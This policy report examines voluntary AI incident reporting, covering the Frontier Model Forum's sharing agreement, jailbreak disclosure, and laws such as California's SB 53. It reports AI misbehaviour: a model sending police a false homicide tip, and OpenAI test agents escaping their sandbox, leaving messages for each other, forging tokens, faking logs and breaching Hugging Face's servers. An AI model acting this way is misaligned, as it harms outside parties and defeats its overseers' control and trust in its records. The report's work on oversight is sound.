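# Voluntary reporting of AI safety incidents and flaws between developers and governments

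## Incidents, flaws and near misses, and the channels for reporting them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes discover that one of their systems has misbehaved, has a weakness others could exploit, or can do something dangerous. Reporting means telling rival companies, governments, the public or the people affected about it, and much of it is voluntary. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly selected websites, a model from the developer Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, and the tip went to spam. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The episode raises the questions of who should be told about such incidents,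 how soon, and what should happen next.

### What there is to report

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) mention a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

A *near miss* stops short of that but creates a foreseeable risk of it. For example, an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) might run a test on a machine that someone has connected to the internet by mistake, but never use the connection. A *flaw* is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. For instance, a model has a flaw if a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request to get a model past its own refusals, works on it, even if only its testers have tried it. A *capability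 of concern* is an ability that could enable large-scale harm, such as giving competent help with a chemical weapon. A model can have such a capability while working as its developers intended.

For Wei and Heim, a flaw is a condition inside the system that can produce an event once the system interacts with the outside world. They call that event an incident whether or not it does harm, so near misses count. Many others use a narrower definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act count only events that led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, also accepts events that nearly led to harm, so a company could truthfully report no incidents to a European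 regulator and still have several entries in the database. California's law SB 53 falls between these approaches. Three of its four kinds of reportable event involve death, injury or other harm, but the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The Philadelphia tip is hard to classify under these terms. No one has identified any harm from it, so under the OECD's definition it is at most a near miss. Whether the model overstepped its limits is arguable. Anthropic had told it never to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms, according to the company's own report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Three US agencies have since coined the term *control incident* for a significant action that an agent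 takes without instruction and against its operator's limits. Those limits may be implicit, by the wording in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), which would make it easier to count the tip as a control incident.

How to count incidents is as unsettled as how to define them. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. That could count as one incident or twenty. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between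 July and October 2026, but gave a personal tally of more than 80. Without an agreed unit, it is hard to say which figure is more accurate.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief of 12 May, is an attempt to pull them apart. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that warns its rivals about a new jailbreak, as part of a continuing exchange, is sharing information. If it formally notifies a designated authority that a defined event has happened, it is reporting an incident. Response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, which falls mainly to the developer's own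 technical, legal and security staff. The Forum's comparison runs like this, in slightly plainer words:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning together, preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware and able to oversee | Containing and repairing |
| Timing | Continuing | After the event, within a set time | At once, when someone identifies the incident |
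| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams, affected parties |

The Frontier Model Forum argues for the separation on the grounds that companies will share information only while they expect no penalty, lawsuit or lost advantage from doing so. If telling a rival about a weakness automatically created a duty to tell a regulator, companies would "rationally limit what they share". The Forum therefore argues that formal reporting needs a precise trigger. It would leave near misses and other early signs mostly to voluntary channels, partly because too many minor reports would make the serious ones harder to notice. The Forum itself handles only information sharing. In slides for a workshop two days later at the National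 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, it stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, and others who argue that harms that seem trivial individually can become severe in aggregate. They add that mature high-risk industries routinely detect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The concern about volume is fair, since someone has to read the reports. But the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, and under the arrangement they prefer, an authority would usually learn of a near miss only if a company chose to disclose it.

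The scheme also fails to provide for reports to affected parties such as the Philadelphia police, who were neither an AI regulator nor a fellow developer. The Forum's comparison lists affected parties only under response.

### Four routes

Sorting reports by who receives them closes that gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper with lead author Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto that the think tank IAPS links to on its site, already proposes that developers report to government, industry and civil society.

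The members of the Frontier Model Forum, who are AI developers, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information with one another about flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. This lets developers fix the same weakness in their own models, but outsiders see very little of what is shared.

Developers can also report to a government, either because a law requires it or voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it told the White House about the Philadelphia tip. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies in federal guidance from October 2026 to meet any legal duties that apply and, beyond those, to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency.

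There are far fewer channels for reporting between governments. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found international institutions that had called for AI incident reporting but none that had put it into practice. In nuclear energy, by contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses the earlier step of deciding when an incident is serious enough to take to the international level. It draws on banking and aviation, where official rules already cover events that caused no harm.

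The last route is disclosure to the public or to the people affected. In the October guidance, the agencies ask companies to publish details, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Otherwise the public depends on journalists and on databases that anyone can add to. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from a case. The people affected may be worse off. The Mitiga executive estimates that about half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party, and that none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. The estimate comes from someone in the security business, but the complaint about the guidance's audience matches the agencies' own description of it.

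### What "voluntary" can mean

The loosest form of voluntary reporting involves no commitment. A developer briefs an agency on a new capability because it thinks this is wise, and it may decide not to the next year. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives the standard reason to expect too few reports of this kind, which is that reporting hurts the company's reputation while everyone else benefits from the information.

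A public promise is a slightly firmer commitment. After the Philadelphia disclosure, Anthropic said it planned to report further unintended behaviour as it came to light, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet based on the *Wall Street Journal*. The self-policing accord that technology leaders signed with President Trump in September 2026 is also a public promise, whatever weight one gives his description of it as "morally binding".

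An agreement between firms gives the signatories obligations to each other. Under the Forum's agreement, a company may use what it learns from another only for listed safety and security purposes. It is not clear how much information the companies share, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The Forum has since claimed concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief does not describe any.

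In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report that cites Bloomberg, describes the same demand as a duty to notify those affected and put things right. No statute backs the demand, so a company that ignores it breaks no reporting law, though it does go against the government's wishes.

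Promises can still have consequences, mostly because other people can check whether they were kept. In a letter posted by the office of US Rep. Casar, the signatories repeated a question that Anthropic had not answered in its first reply. They also noted the company's commitment to an independent review with the evaluation group METR, and pointed out that OpenAI had already published a full technical report on its own incident. In the United States, a regulator might also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, which consumer law forbids. Sharing between firms is reciprocal, so a firm that takes information without giving any may find that the others tell it less.

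### Six questions for any arrangement

Reporting arrangements that look similar can differ considerably in who reports, who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, what protects the reporter, and what the recipient does with it. Wei and Heim developed a framework of seven design choices while studying nine safety-critical industries. It covers most of these points but does not include deadlines.

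The developer is the obvious reporter, but its monitoring software misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms are too diffuse for any developer or operator to detect, so reporting them depends on the people harmed.

How frank developers are depends partly on who receives their reports. A company has little reason to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can fine it for them. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes of reporting, learning from what went wrong and holding someone responsible for it, and observe that few systems achieve both. They suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems.

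The trigger for a report may be harm, a breach of the operator's limits, the discovery of a flaw or a new capability. The trigger matters as much as who receives the report, because a company required to report only harm need not disclose that a test machine was online if no harm resulted.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when the clock starts. In Philadelphia, 72 days passed between the tip and its discovery, and another nine before the police learned of it. A deadline that runs from discovery would ignore the longer delay and might reward a company for not looking. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines that vary with severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a finished analysis of causes, because they produce hasty and unreliable reports. That is a good argument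 against requiring one complete report early, but a weaker one against short deadlines in general. The European Commission's draft template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, starts with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report.

Interests clash most openly over how to protect those who report. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could want the same document. A rule might keep the reporter's name confidential, or limit how others can use the report against the company. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* also raises the possibility of liability protection, or regulatory credit for good faith, for firms that disclose near misses. Each of these protections makes it harder for others to hold the company to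 account.

Finally, the recipient has to decide what to do with the report. It may pass it on, publish it, order an audit, take action against the company or do nothing. The Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not guarantee the capacity to act on them, and here its interests and the public's seem to coincide. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates national arrangements, has a useful test for this. It checks whether an official channel exists and whether the authorities have published any record since 2024 of receiving, handling or reporting a specific AI incident. In the United States, part of the groundwork has yet to be done. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST lists AI-specific information sharing and reporting among the subjects it plans to examine, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

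## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks in their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched the Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to set up such exchanges. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the firms' technical experts and lawyers to define what rivals could tell each other and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

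### Members and terms

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum's four founders in May 2024, bringing it to six members. In June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that all six are party to what he called a "side agreement" on information sharing (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to the end of July 2026, shows no later member.

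The large developers outside the Forum include xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies. It listed duties for the three Chinese developers to report unlawful content to the Chinese authorities, but no exchange with industry. Warnings shared within the Forum therefore have no known route to any of these four companies. The Forum said in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It was still working on this three months later.

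The Forum has described the agreement several times, but its list of publications does not include the agreement itself. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum says it "enables" signatories to share, which sounds more like permission than a duty. None of the public descriptions includes a deadline.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine safety and security purposes for which a company may use the information it receives. They include detecting threats, designing tests, strengthening safeguards, planning incident response and looking for the same weakness in its own systems. The company may also use the information in training, for example to generate synthetic data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use a rival's warning about a new capability to build a better product. It is unclear how anyone would notice a breach, because a company's safety staff and product staff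 often work on the same model. The Forum has not said who checks for breaches or what the penalty would be.

### The three categories

Anything a member shares has to fit one of three categories. The first is "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws", which covers anything that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model malfunction) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). These all involve an attacker, but the definition is broader. A model that ignores its operator's instructions unprompted arguably has a weakness too, though the Forum does not mention that case. The agreement's overall scope also narrows the category, so a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent clearly qualifies, while one that only produces insults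 probably does not.

Threats, the second category, are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members might share the names of likely attackers, their methods, or technical traces that help others recognise an attack. The model has to be the target, so the definition seems to exclude a fraudster who pays for an ordinary account and asks for help with scam emails. Members may apply the definition more loosely in practice, though. Before the agreement, the Forum had briefed members on lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which according to the Future of Life Institute cover influence campaigns run with the company's models.

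The third category is capabilities of concern. The Forum's examples are abilities related to weapons development, offensive hacking and model autonomy. The Forum does not say when a company should tell the others about such a capability. A warning before release would give them the most time to prepare, but it would also reveal how far ahead the company's unreleased model was. Companies therefore probably have more reason to withhold these warnings than warnings about jailbreaks, which reveal little about future products.

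### The path of a shared jailbreak

A researcher outside the industry could plausibly find a jailbreak that works on models from several Forum members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that researchers keep finding "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, even in the most advanced models. Not every technique carries over between companies, however. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by Gleave's non-profit FAR.AI in July 2026, describes running the same attacks on four frontier models and finding hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest but none against the two strongest. Each company would therefore have to try the technique on its own models to know whether they were vulnerable.

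The researcher first has to tell one of the companies, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both require the researcher to be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary schemes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

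Barton-Cooper and Gleave also read the non-disclosure agreements as leaving it unclear whether the researcher may warn the second and third companies directly. As quoted, Anthropic's terms bind participants in the programme, so they would not obviously stop Anthropic itself from passing the finding to other Forum members, but the researcher would have to rely on Anthropic to do so. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 avoids this problem because anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

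Next, the company decides how serious the finding is. Until recently each developer used its own scale, often unpublished. In mid-2026 Anthropic released a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The scale measures that help against the tools available at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

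In November 2026 the Forum followed with a framework with four very similar categories. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS, the common severity score for software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* acknowledges that, without a common method, organisations may assess the same jailbreak differently. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December. Its announcement quotes executives from every member except Meta. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, and the announcement does not tie any rating to a decision to alert other members.

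The decision to share information is the least documented step. The Forum has said that it built legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange, and that members have used it. It has not said who decides to send a jailbreak, whether every member receives the full technique, or how long this takes. The closest thing to a documented example came before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and the Forum arranged for researchers at other firms to be notified. This shows that the companies can warn each other, although Anthropic was publishing these findings anyway.

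The last step is for members to fix the flaws they are warned about. The agreement lets them use shared information to test their own models and improve their safeguards, but there is no public record of one member fixing a particular jailbreak after a warning from another.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that researchers at Amazon allegedly got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic later redeployed the model. Amazon and Anthropic are both Forum members, so this looks like the kind of finding the agreement was written for. Even in a case this well known, outsiders cannot tell from the published accounts whether Amazon used the Forum's channel to warn Anthropic, or whether the other members heard about the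 technique before the government acted.

### What the members have shared

In its February 2026 update, its fullest report on results, the Forum says that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, and mentions security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The word "repositories" suggests collections of techniques, which would be more useful for testing than a single warning. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity.

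The update does not include the number of items members shared, the number from each company, or how long the others waited for them. It also gives no example of a vulnerability that a member fixed as a result. The Frontier Model Forum gave no examples in May either, when it claimed improvements at member firms. It had listed no further progress report among its publications by the end of July.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak could help attackers before every affected company has fixed it. But the Forum doesn't publish totals either, though the number of warnings in a year or the typical delay between discovery and notification would be almost useless to an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public figures on how much members use the channel. Until the Forum publishes some, the evidence that the agreement works consists of the Forum's own statements.

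### The April 2026 exchange on model copying

The best-known use of the Forum's channel is to detect "adversarial distillation". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported on 6 April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum for this purpose. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains much of the older one's ability at far lower cost. Companies often do this with their own models. The three companies call it adversarial when an outsider does it without permission, usually in breach of the terms of service.

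Bloomberg attributed the story to people familiar with the matter. Hindustan Times, which carried the text under almost the same headline, adds that OpenAI confirmed its part while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Some later accounts made the arrangement sound more official. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says the firms "announced plans" and would report publicly on the copying. Bloomberg's story describes no such announcement.

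Six weeks earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* had argued that copying a model creates a safety risk because the copy can acquire the model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, someone who copies a model's coding skill need not copy its refusals to write malware. Meserole developed the argument before Congress, saying that foreign rivals could use copying to speed up their own AI programmes, which state-linked hackers could then turn against the United States. He added that once a copied model is openly released, anyone can misuse it without safeguards to stop them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* takes the security concern further, arguing that the companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient, so the government should step in.

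Commercial motives could explain the agreement just as easily. The Bloomberg text describes a worry that imitations could undercut the American companies on price and take their customers. It also cites an estimate by US officials, relayed by an anonymous source, that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the exchange as an effort to protect the firms' commercial edge.

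Both accounts are probably right, but the companies' benefit is more certain than the public's. The companies gain from preventing any copy, even a harmless customer-service chatbot, but the public is safer only if the copy would have had dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards than the original. Sharing jailbreaks is different, because fixing them makes the models safer regardless of who profits. Missing safeguards are a serious concern for copies with advanced coding or biology skills, but that does not justify treating every breach of the terms of service as a safety matter.

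The Bloomberg text also does not say whether the companies exchanged information under the 2025 agreement or some other arrangement within the Forum. Large-scale copying through disguised accounts could count as unauthorised access, which would make it a threat under the agreement's second category. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such copying is difficult to detect because people use the same methods for legitimate purposes. A researcher who asks a model to explain how it graded a set of answers may look much like someone harvesting its reasoning. Companies that share signs of suspicious use could therefore also share information about honest customers. Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on what competition law allows companies to share, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

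### Unauthorised actions, harm to users and governments

In many of the 2026 incidents, models acted outside their limits without an attacker, and the agreement has no category for such events. A company could still share the flaw or capability behind such an event, but could leave out the event itself. If an agent got around its controls, for example, the weakness in those controls might fit the first category, and an unexpected ability to act alone might fit the third. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would be hard to fit into any category, since it involved no weapon, cyberattack or obvious large-scale danger.

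Harm to individual users is further from the agreement's purpose. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that in 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update after finding it overly flattering and agreeable. Other developers could have learned from the incident, and such a model arguably fails to function as intended. But the problem is unrelated to the national-security risks that define the agreement's scope, so the firms would have to discuss it elsewhere.

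Governments are not part of the exchange either. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". Meserole said many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models. The Future of Life Institute found that, as of November 2025, Anthropic had committed to notify the government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim" to share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. The Institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

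A company may always report what it discovers about its own model. Whether it may pass a rival's warning to a government is less clear, because none of the nine permitted uses mentions this. The unpublished text may address the question, and a legal duty to report could override the agreement. Under the public terms alone, five companies could learn that the sixth had built a model with a dangerous capability without having clear permission to tell the authorities.

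## The Hugging Face breach and what the reporting laws required

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. No person directed them. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and went looking for the answers. Several parties have since published detailed accounts that show, almost day by day, who knew about the problem and whom they told. California officials concluded that the state's AI incident law required none of this reporting.

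### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages inside the test environment. Within a week, agents were leaving messages for one another there. By 26 May some had got online, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. Agents had also begun using credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, although OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July breach.

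On 27 June staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI shut it down. The next day the company told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

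OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios is more critical, reporting in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. By the first week of July, OpenAI had already had several incidents in which its agents acted outside their limits.

JFrog heard about the flaw in its software within a day, because security teams routinely report flaws to a product's maker. There was no similar custom of telling anyone outside the company running the tests that its agents had found the flaw by themselves and used it to take over a system. That would arguably have been more useful to other developers than news of the flaw, because they run similar tests on similar models.

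### Who knew what in July

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and stopped on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July another alert at OpenAI pointed to odd behaviour in an ExploitGym run, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an attack on its systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) singled out this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* because OpenAI learned that it was responsible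 by trying to warn the victim. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might have identified the source without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and the public the day after. The main intervals were:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach (20 July) | about 55 |
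| Alert about the ExploitGym run (27 June) | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers (11 July) | 14 |
| Agents first run code on the servers (11 July) | Hugging Face's public notice (16 July) | 5 |
| Agents first run code on the servers (11 July) | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach (20 July) | 9 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the breach (20 July) | OpenAI tells Hugging Face (20 July) | 0 |
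| OpenAI connects its agents to the breach (20 July) | OpenAI's public statement (21 July) | 1 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the breach (20 July) | OpenAI's technical report (26 August) | 37 |

OpenAI reported the breach quickly once it understood what had happened. Most of the delay came earlier, while staff treated the agents' behaviour as a technical nuisance inside a test. As with the Philadelphia tip, a reporting deadline that started at discovery would not have shortened that earlier delay.

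OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the breach, according to Zaheed Kara's policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (18 September 2026). In California, two state Assembly committees had already planned a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for 10 August. John Lindsay of OpenAI said there that the company had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the US and British government AI institutes, among others, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

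### The technical reports

Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on 28 July. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they found the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. Outsiders could also use the timeline to check OpenAI's account, which was that its models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's evidence supported this.

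OpenAI described the breach at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, then released its 37-page report three weeks later. The report included details unflattering to OpenAI, such as the earlier warnings and the decision to let the June run continue. It also described how the agents had used other outside services, including an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

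The same day, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, which OpenAI had requested, of how the agents behaved and worked together. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the local news site Mission Local.

OpenAI set the limits of this outside review. Mission Local reports that it covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the behaviour began, or the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI praised their work but said that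 it hardly addressed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's own account of who inside the company knew what in May and June.

### The access to Medicare

In a second case involving OpenAI, the people affected waited much longer to be told. The access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August, told the Australian government in September and testified about it in October.

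Depending on the exact dates within those months, the government was notified 63 to 121 days after the access. OpenAI took at least 32 days to discover what had happened, and the notice came 1 to 60 days after that discovery. A 15-day deadline from discovery, like California's, would have allowed a September notice only if OpenAI made the discovery on or after 17 August.

Hugging Face had detected the intruder and announced the attack, so OpenAI could compare the announcement with its own evidence. A victim that does not notice an attack depends on the developer to search its own logs and report the attack to the victim.

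### What California's law required

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The duty applies to any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. There are four kinds of critical safety incident in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces:

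- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

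The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

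The breach closely matched the description of conduct, since OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and no one has suggested damage approaching a billion dollars, so the first three kinds do not apply. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident had not met the threshold. He acknowledged that the state knew about it, and about similar cases at Anthropic and Meta, through voluntary public disclosure.

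Deception is harder to rule out. The agents forged an access token to gain control of Artifactory and, according to METR, falsified some of their logs. SB 53 exempts deceptive behaviour only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, a narrower exemption than Mission Local implies by describing the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit software flaws, so it was arguably not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI.

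The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that trying to cheat on a test is very different from killing 50 people. A critic could respond that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrative control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The discussion at the hearing was about deaths and financial damage, and the committees' background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California Assembly, 2026), also omits deception from its summary of what companies must report. The officials' conclusion is plainly right for three of the four kinds of incident, but they should have publicly explained their conclusion about the fourth.

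The law can cover an incident that occurs while a developer is testing an unreleased model. The state's reporting form must ask whether an incident was associated with a model's internal use, so the legislature evidently expected such reports. The research model behind most of the attack was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercially available OpenAI model that played a smaller part.

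If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to file a report. Counting from 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. If the June alert had counted as discovery of a reportable incident, the deadline would have been 12 July, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems. A developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

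A report under SB 53 can also be very short. It must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

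Normally every three months, the largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The May and June warnings might have reached officials this way if OpenAI had judged them relevant to such a risk. Even then, the state would have received the company's assessment of the risk rather than notice that something had gone wrong.

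### What European law required

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
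- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

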